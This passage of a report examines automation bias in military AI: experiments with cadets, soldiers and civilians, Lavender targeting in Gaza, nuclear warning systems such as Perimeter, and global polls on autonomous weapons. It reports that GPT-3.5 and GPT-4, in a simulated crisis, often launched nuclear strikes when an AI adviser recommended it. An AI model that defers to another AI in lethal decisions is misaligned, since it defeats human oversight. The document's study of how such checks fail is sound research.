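Reminding people that they are responsible has had disappointing results. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring with AI support, participants warned about system errors made an average of 22 clicks on one set of detailed pages in the first task, compared with 14.5 for those told they were responsible for the decision and 12.5 for the control group. The groups had only about 30 people each and individuals varied a great deal, so the exact figures don't mean much. BrainFacts reports that stressing responsibility did not help, but showing separate ratings instead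 of a single overall score did. Anton's seven is a single overall score, and the captain might check more if her screen showed the soldier cousin, the road past the barracks and the ambiguous text as separate items.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2011 review of 74 studies, *Automation bias*, also identifies promising design changes, including moving the advice on the screen, showing how confident the system is, and giving information instead of a recommendation. Explanations of the machine's reasoning are less dependable. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Both highly technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* describes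 clinical research in which explanations did lead users to think for longer when they disagreed with the model.

Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting users to verify some things themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted the habit of anchoring on the first suggestion. To apply this, a reviewer could record her own judgement of the evidence before the score appears. Making rejection easy would also help. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that tired reviewers will lean towards approval if approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification. Jovchevski and colleagues propose software that deliberately adds friction by prompting the operator to reflect, though their case for it is a philosophical argument, not a trial.

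An independent check needs evidence from another source, and a second look at the Minab database would not have supplied it. The person checking must also still have the skill to judge that evidence, which can fade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI for three months became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it.

Checking recommendations also takes time. At 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 recommendations takes 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could staff. Checking 10,000 takes more than 300 shifts. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if operators have no reasonable chance to verify a target, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. They apply this argument to the reports about Lavender. On that view, teaching B. about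 automation bias would have done little unless his superiors had also given him more than 20 seconds to check each target.

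## Experiments on soldiers, cadets and civilians

Most studies of automation bias have tested pilots, doctors and students. Officers who approve strikes may behave differently because they work under orders and are deciding whether to kill someone. Since 2022, several teams have tested soldiers, cadets and civilians on military tasks. Participants generally deferred to AI much less than the reports from Gaza suggest.

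### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing taper, wing tips and tail. Respondents began with five practice rounds, with immediate feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the pictures showed only part of the aircraft.

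After most answers, respondents received a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. Respondents could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about the technology. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, while those who know a little may overestimate their understanding, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. People who know a lot should be better at judging when to check. Horowitz and Kahn combined each respondent's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a score from 0 to 1. They then estimated how often people with each score would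 change their answer after receiving the AI's input. The rate rose from 20 per cent at the lowest score to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score.

The rise is better supported than the fall because few respondents had high scores. The average score was 0.23, about three quarters of respondents scored below 0.32, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients put the curve's peak at a score of about 0.42. The curve falls to 16 per cent only at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where it gives about 19 per cent. The best-informed respondents may therefore have relied on the AI about as much as the least informed.

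Half the advice was good, so a changed answer could be a correction. The respondents who did badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. When those with little AI background changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, they corrected a mistake only about half the time and introduced one the rest of the time. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of their changes were corrections.

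Many respondents had little reason to stick to their first answers, since they identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly and guessing would have given them 2.5. Those who got none right in practice later changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Respondents changed more answers after advice from a well-tested human analyst than from a well-tested AI, but when the adviser was still in testing, they changed more after advice from the AI.

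The survey covered people in the United States, Australia, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan and South Korea. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted their estimates for country but did not compare countries, so their results can't show whether, for example, Chinese respondents relied on AI more than Swedish ones. In Russia and China they surveyed only people in cities, which would have complicated such a comparison.

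### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

They looked for errors in the easier rounds, in which a careful respondent could always work out the right answer. They counted switching to a wrong AI answer as automation bias and failing to switch to a right one as algorithm aversion. The cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent.

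These figures understate how easily people were misled, because they are shares of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues also analysed 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. In this analysis, the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Nearly all of the increase comes from leaving out the trials with right advice, as a simple division shows:

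| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Same share after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets' result is based on only 20 mistakes, so their true rate could plausibly be from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. Even 12.1 per cent is below the plausible range for the public, which starts at 15 per cent.

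The 45 per cent figure for algorithm aversion is harder to believe. It amounts to about 90 per cent of the trials in which the advice was right, which would mean both groups almost never accepted a correction. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts people half the time, however good they are at the task, so the easier rounds should have produced about 260 such trials for the cadets. The published total of 516 is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice.

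The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the respondent. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

A rough adjustment for each group's accuracy changes the result. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally good, the cadets had about 59 chances to let the AI correct a mistake and took 29, while the public had about 380 and took 78. By this estimate, cadets rejected half of the useful corrections and the public rejected four fifths. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would be less averse to AI but concluded that their data contradicted this. The adjusted figures would support the prediction and would also widen the gap in automation bias, to about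 10 per cent for cadets and 35 per cent for the public. The adjustment is rough because people had unlimited time in practice and only seconds afterwards.

The published rates for changing an answer after any kind of advice are inconsistent too. The summary tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The text may count only some of the changes, though Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the public.

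Using the lower set of figures, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the message described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference to the cadets. The comparable public responded to neither the level of testing nor the type of adviser.

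Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of calibrated trust. But the cadets were responding to how the adviser was described, and both kinds of adviser were right only half the time. In a real headquarters, the description would come from the manufacturer or a commander, and cadets who trust a system more because someone vouches for it could be misled by an exaggerated test report.

Training could explain the cadets' better results. West Point teaches all its students about working with AI, and they can expect to use such systems in combat. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI tools. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, in return for a tiny bonus in their course grade. Those who did may have been keener or more careful than the rest.

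The cadets were also both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public. Cadets who agreed that it has many beneficial uses outnumbered those who disagreed by about 88 percentage points, compared with about 73 points among the public. But cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by seven points, while among the public those who agreed were ahead by 27 points.

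### Shoot or hold fire

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues gave Australian officer cadets a task closer to killing. Each cadet played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, protecting a reconnaissance team 500 metres away, and watched 12 short films. In each film, a person appeared near the team and took out a rifle, another gun, a camera or a phone. The cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse, but had orders to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had labels like those image-recognition software adds to video, and some of the labels were wrong.

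The labels had no significant effect on the 54 cadets who took part in August 2024. The researchers suspected that nobody needed a label because the films were so clear. They darkened and blurred the films for another 27 cadets in September, and the labels again had no significant effect.

The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect in the blurred films. When a person in military clothing held a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, but even that difference was not statistically significant. The result is some evidence that people ignore software when it contradicts what they can see for themselves, but it is weak evidence about what they do when they can't see clearly.

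The cadets made many mistakes that AI did not cause. The researchers' model implies that when a person in military clothing took out the unusually shaped camera and the label was wrong, 68 per cent of cadets would shoot in the clear films and 80 per cent in the blurred ones. For the clear films, the estimate is the same with a correct label.

The figures reported by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that participants shot too readily, although the researchers concluded that participants tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger. They report that in clear films cadets were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, and 69 per cent when they should have shot. These numbers are consistent with the study's other results only if they mean that 96 per cent of the decisions to hold fire were right and 69 per cent of the shots were right. If half the films showed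 a weapon, the cadets shot about 42 per cent of the unarmed people in the clear films and slightly more than half of them in the blurred films.

This weakens the assumption that people decide well when software doesn't influence them. In a real war, better labels might have saved some of those people if the cadets had paid attention to the labels.

### A replica of an Israeli system

The largest of the military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants considered strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human analysts.

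Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because they worried about AI's limits and about who would be accountable. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

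They also tested whether explanations would help, by giving participants more of the information behind a recommendation. According to their abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced on his security blog in *AI for Military Support*, this reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky goes further in his own account, saying that more detail eliminated the gap between AI and human intelligence.

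He mainly objects that scholars repeat the claim about automation bias in targeting so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone has tested it. His objection is reasonable, and the study deserves attention because it is large and used real military personnel. He also warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

One limitation is that people can prefer human advice and still show automation bias. Suppose 100 proposed strikes are all mistakes, and officers approve 70 when an analyst proposes them but only 60 when software does. The officers trust the software less than the analyst, yet they still approve 60 strikes they should have rejected. To find out whether a system is trusted too much, researchers have to compare people's decisions with the right answers, as the aircraft experiments did, and not only with the decisions people make on human advice.

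Less aversion to AI advice isn't always an improvement. An explanation does harm if it leads an officer to accept a bad recommendation, and explanations often did little to improve accuracy in the research Romeo and Conti reviewed.

A reader of Schneier's blog who had worked with intelligence analysts pointed out that a list of a system's inputs doesn't show whether anything is missing. The captain's screen might accurately list Anton's cousin, his phone calls and the road past the barracks, but she still wouldn't know that the software had left out the other meaning of his text message.

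### What senior officers say

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military will draw its generals and admirals. He asked what would make the officers trust AI, but didn't test how they would use its advice.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, such as the technology's purpose, its precision, how much people controlled it, and how many civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust in each version. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters when all of them change at once.

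On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 in the versions with the most deaths. Officers trusted AI less when it carried out strikes than when it collected intelligence. They trusted it more under American or international regulation than under none.

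One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that it would be a big part of the future. Another was willing to accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

Other research on soldiers' attitudes has found a similar mix of interest and caution. Lushenko cites a study in which senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations. He also cites Macdonald and Schneider's finding that soldiers prefer crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground are under fire. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier research on the military found that people who trusted AI in theory were still conservative about how to use and supervise it.

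These attitudes may not protect anyone in practice. Lushenko told the officers he surveyed how many civilians the technology had killed, and they trusted it less when the number was high. An officer who approves a strike knows only an estimate of the deaths, which often comes from the software whose advice she is supposed to check. If the estimate is two deaths when the real number will be 20, her concern for civilians won't make her more suspicious. Lushenko also acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the sleeplessness and anxiety of a crisis.

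### Why Gaza could look so different

Israeli personnel were reluctant to trust a replica targeting system, but Israeli officers in the war reportedly approved each of Lavender's choices in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues explain the difference in a footnote, writing that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

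They cite The Washington Post for this, but the article is a poor basis for dismissing what B. told +972 Magazine. It reports that some checks were longer, but that officers at times had to confirm only that a target was male. The footnote also partly matches B.'s account, since he too said that his superiors decided how much error to accept.

The reports and the experiments can both be accurate, because B. worked under orders that no participant had. Once the military had permitted its officers to adopt Lavender's lists, an officer could distrust the software and still approve its targets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that if procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of that excess trust is the organisation's decision, not the individual's automation bias. By that definition, B. may not have had automation bias, though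 the men on his list were in the same danger.

The participants in the experiments also had no quota. A cadet could reject the AI's advice about an aircraft without penalty and move on to the next picture, whereas commanders in Gaza kept demanding more targets from B. and his colleagues. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, including the questions about AI, which is too short to reproduce the boredom and exhaustion of checking dozens of men a day for weeks.

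Long use can also lead people to stop checking. Lavender's users had heard that it was right 90 per cent of the time, and they saw its output every day. The aircraft advice was right only half the time, so people had little reason to rely on it. In Skitka's flight simulator, where the aid was right 94 per cent of the time, students followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, while the West Point cadets followed about 8 per cent of the wrong advice they received. The tasks and people were too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with accurate systems making people less vigilant.

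The aircraft experiments may also have protected respondents from automation bias by making them give their own answer before they saw the advice, which is one of the suggested remedies. Lavender's users, by contrast, started with a name that the software had already marked. In the easier rounds, respondents could also check an aircraft's wings and tail against a guide within seconds, whereas an officer has no such guide for judging whether a man belongs to Hamas.

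The effect of real deaths is harder to judge. They might make an officer more careful than someone clicking through a survey. But an officer who rejects a real target may fear that the man will go on to kill her friends, while refusing an imaginary strike has no consequences. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching.

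Anger could also affect decisions to strike. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* on the same blog, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. B. said everyone around him had lost people on 7 October.

Kahn and colleagues measured only errors of commission in the aircraft experiments. When participants received no advice, their first answer stood and the round ended, so the researchers could not test for errors of omission like the one reported before the Minab strike.

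A commander can also lose control of a decision before she receives any advice. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach her. He imagines software highlighting one building on a screen full of structures and heat signatures while aircraft run low on fuel. She might examine that building sceptically and reject it, but never consider the others. Participants in the experiments judged one aircraft, person or strike at a time, so they had no chance to notice what the software had left out.

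Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with teams could test the effect of orders to trust an algorithm. An experiment closer to the conditions in Gaza would have officers review several hundred files over a week, using a system that is right nine times out of ten. Half of the officers would have a commander who demanded more approvals, and the other half could take as long as they liked. If only the officers under pressure approved most of the targets the system got wrong, the main problem would be the demand for targets. If both groups did, the officers would be trusting the system too much even without being told to.

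## Nuclear decisions

Nuclear forces can't learn about their software's errors the way conventional forces can. An officer who reviews hundreds of bombing targets may learn how often the software is wrong, and the military can change its procedures after a mistake, as Central Command did after Minab. But no country has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack with which to train or test its warning software. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if fired from a submarine near the coast, so a leader who wants to respond before it lands has only minutes to decide. A leader who launches because of a false alarm can't call the missiles back.

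Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even a good alarm is hard to interpret. Suppose a warning system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis that raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the same alarm would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. The person on duty therefore has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which no sensor measures. The false-alarm rate is also partly a guess, since confirming it would take decades.

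### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that an American nuclear attack was on its way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the computer was wrong and correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

Horowitz, who also worked on the aircraft experiments, writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Nobody can know how close war came, because even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe the alarm and choose to retaliate.

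Oko did not use machine learning. Horowitz worries that an army with a more impressive system might use fewer watch officers or none, or might keep an officer whose automation bias stops him from doubting the system the way Petrov doubted Oko.

A second Soviet program, VRYAN, estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased output contributed to a scare that year in which they raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. No watch officer could have prevented this by rejecting a single alarm, as Petrov did, because the error, like the one in the Minab database, was in the data that people had entered.

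### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make sure it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once somebody had switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no communications link to the leadership, it transferred the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

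Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that Moscow deployed it, but Horowitz treats this as disputed in his own article. He adds that, by most accounts, the system would also have fired communication rockets to pass on the order to launch. If the official in the bunker had to fire those rockets, a person still made the decision, but if they fired automatically, his authority meant little. Some form of Perimeter may still be active.

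According to these descriptions, Perimeter required an actual nuclear explosion, so Petrov's false alarm could not have set it off. The system might even have made such alarms less dangerous, since a leader who is sure of retaliation after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs a dead hand to deter attacks. But such a system has to work perfectly during a nuclear war, and nobody can test it under those conditions.

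### An AI adviser in a simulated crisis

For an undergraduate thesis, a researcher put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea and had one minute and 45 seconds for each. In each crisis they read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI.

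After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose adviser had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an adviser. In the third group, whose adviser had made one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, 9.1 per cent launched.

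These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean that 11, 3 and 4 people launched. The numbers are small, and most participants had no relevant expertise. None had a human adviser, so they might have followed a confident general as readily as they followed the AI. Still, the result supports the suspicion that people stop checking a system with a good record. The record here was four crises, while a real operator might have seen years of correct readings.

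Showing operators an AI failure during training seems like an easy remedy, but the experiment couldn't show whether it would also make them dismiss a correct warning, because the last crisis was always a false alarm.

The researcher gave the same crises to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that are now long out of date. In the last crisis, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs with the reliable adviser, and GPT-4 in four of ten. Neither launched without the adviser. Newer models may behave differently, but an army that uses one AI to check another should first find out whether the checking AI simply follows the other.

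### Giving up control on purpose

The people in that experiment deferred to a machine without meaning to. A leader might also hand over the decision deliberately, to frighten an enemy. A threat of nuclear attack against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel, because his opponent then knows that the only way to avoid a crash is to swerve. An automated launch system might make a nuclear threat more convincing in the same way.

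Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin controls the launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat Putin controlled.

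| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | higher | more than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | higher | no significant difference | higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | no significant difference | higher | no significant difference |

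In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the non-automated one. The second sample read milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The members of parliament also read the milder wording, but saw both versions of the threat. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent either way, yet their support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when the launch was automated, a difference of about ten people in a group of 117.

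Oddly, the politicians became more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that an automated launch system would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Overall, the evidence that automation helps a country get its way is weak. The scenario also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the enemy that the system is on. Intelligence agencies confirmed this in the scenario, but a real government's enemies might suspect that it had kept a way to switch the system off.

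### Which countries would take the risk

Horowitz argues that the countries most likely to automate dangerously are those that doubt they could strike back after a nuclear attack. A country with enough hidden submarines or mobile missiles can wait to see whether an alarm is real, because it can still retaliate if it is. But one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first strike has a reason to launch on warning, authorize junior commanders to launch, or let a machine launch. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate.

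He also expects autocrats to take more risks, because they distrust their own soldiers and a machine will not disobey an order to launch. But autocrats also dislike giving up control, so they could be either more or less willing to take risks.

Russia fits the theory only partly. It has one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals, yet Putin has described an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The Soviet Union also had a huge arsenal when it developed Perimeter, but it feared that nobody would be left to order a launch. The theory works better if confidence in striking back includes confidence that leaders and communications would survive. Horowitz says there is too little evidence to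 test any of this properly.

AI could also make automation more attractive by making countries feel less secure. Drones and sensors linked by AI might track an enemy's mobile launchers and submarines, leaving the enemy less sure that these weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy, because a launcher can move before a missile reaches it, and monitoring the oceans would take huge numbers of sensors and better batteries.

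The opposite view is that AI could make nuclear war less likely by reducing false alarms. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and it would not get tired or angry. Horowitz takes this possibility seriously and warns that people could also trust good software too little, and so disregard it when it could expose a false alarm. Armed forces presumably have years of sensor data from ordinary days and missile tests, which they could use to train software to recognise harmless signals. But they can't test whether software that filters out more false alarms would also filter out a real attack.

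These two arguments are compatible because they concern different uses of AI. Better warning helps most when a leader can safely wait. If a country fears losing its weapons within minutes, its leader may instead use the time saved to launch sooner. The same software could therefore make a secure country safer and an insecure one more dangerous, so there is reason to worry about launch policies as much as about the software's accuracy.

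### What the pledges cover

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement rules out machines launching nuclear weapons on their own, but it doesn't cover the systems that warn a president of an attack or advise him how to respond. If software falsely reported an attack and a president ordered retaliation two minutes later, the order would still be consistent with the statement. Perimeter might also meet this standard, if the official in the bunker really had a choice.

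The United States had already gone further in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. France and Britain have used nearly the same words. "Informing" seems to cover warnings and advice, but a person can be in the loop and still accept whatever the software reports. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

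In December 2025, the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies on how they would do this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the votes against. China must have abstained, since RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

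The United States, Britain and France voted against a demand close to what they had already promised. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Americans objected to a broader resolution on military AI because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". They may have had the same worry about the nuclear resolution, since a country can reinterpret its own promise more easily than a rule that others helped to write.

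The pledges remain political statements. In November 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* noted that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February without a successor. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to agree on a final document, even after the chair cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

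AI is entering the systems around decisions to use nuclear weapons. In June, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though work on protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack continued. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that safeguards were lagging and called for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also called for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

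Such a safeguard could require an officer to confirm every alarm with a second type of sensor before reporting an attack, or to train each year on a warning system that fails. Countries could adopt such rules without revealing where their submarines are. Checking that other countries follow them would be much harder, because outsiders can't see how much of a warning system is automatic. Horowitz also expects the countries least sure they could strike back to be the least willing to give up automatic launch.

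## What the public thinks in different countries

Most people in most countries tell pollsters they oppose autonomous weapons. They mind much less if AI finds targets for a person to approve, which is how armies mostly use it. Their answers also depend a good deal on how the question is worded and what they believe about the machine's mistakes.

Polls matter to campaigners partly because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" when no treaty yet covers a weapon. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in *Losing Humanity* in 2012, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have since used polls as evidence of the public conscience.

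### The campaign's polls

Polls by the market research company Ipsos found that 56 per cent of people across the countries covered opposed using autonomous weapons in 2017, 61 per cent in 2018 and 62 per cent in 2020. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that commissioned the last two polls, presents this as growing opposition. Ipsos's release on the first poll, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, names no sponsor.

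Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) gives the most complete country figures from the 2018 poll. Majorities opposed lethal autonomous weapons in 22 of the 26 countries. The table shows 11 of the 26.

| Country, 2018 | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% | 18% |
| China | 32% | 60% | 8% |
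| United States | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Britain | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| Russia | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| South Korea | 15% | 74% | 11% |
| Germany | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| Japan | 14% | 48% | 38% |
| Turkey | 12% | 78% | 10% |

Average opposition rose by five points in the second poll, which Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, took as a sign that public sentiment was hardening. About two of those points came from China and Turkey, where opposition rose by 24 and 21 points. Views that move so far in under two years are probably not very settled. Ipsos also slightly revised the question between polls, and it warns that its online samples in China and Turkey are richer and better connected than the population as a whole.

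Average opposition to fully autonomous weapons hardly changed after 2018. Human Rights Watch put opposition in the 2020 poll at 62 per cent of nearly 19,000 people, while Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives 61 per cent of 20,505. Opposition still changed in individual countries, rising to 59 per cent in Japan, perhaps because some of the many undecided people there had made up their minds. India was again the exception, and according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong* it was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents.

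### How the question changes the answer

In 2018, Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons. It then explained that these weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. The explanation is fair, but people may be more likely to object to a weapon if they have just heard that the UN has moral questions about it.

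Carpenter and Horowitz argued in 2016 about the wording of surveys on autonomous weapons. Carpenter's 2013 survey had found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed these weapons, including a majority of the military personnel surveyed. Horowitz then published an experiment in which opposition weakened when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that his design made opposition look more conditional than it was. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that nearly all survey questions, including hers, bias people. He added that a person who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so a simple poll can't show how much of the opposition is about autonomy.

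Later American polls support his first point. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* describes a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Anyone who believes that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia chose its own target will think that another nation has already developed them. A government that wants public support for such weapons may therefore only need to convince people that an enemy has them.

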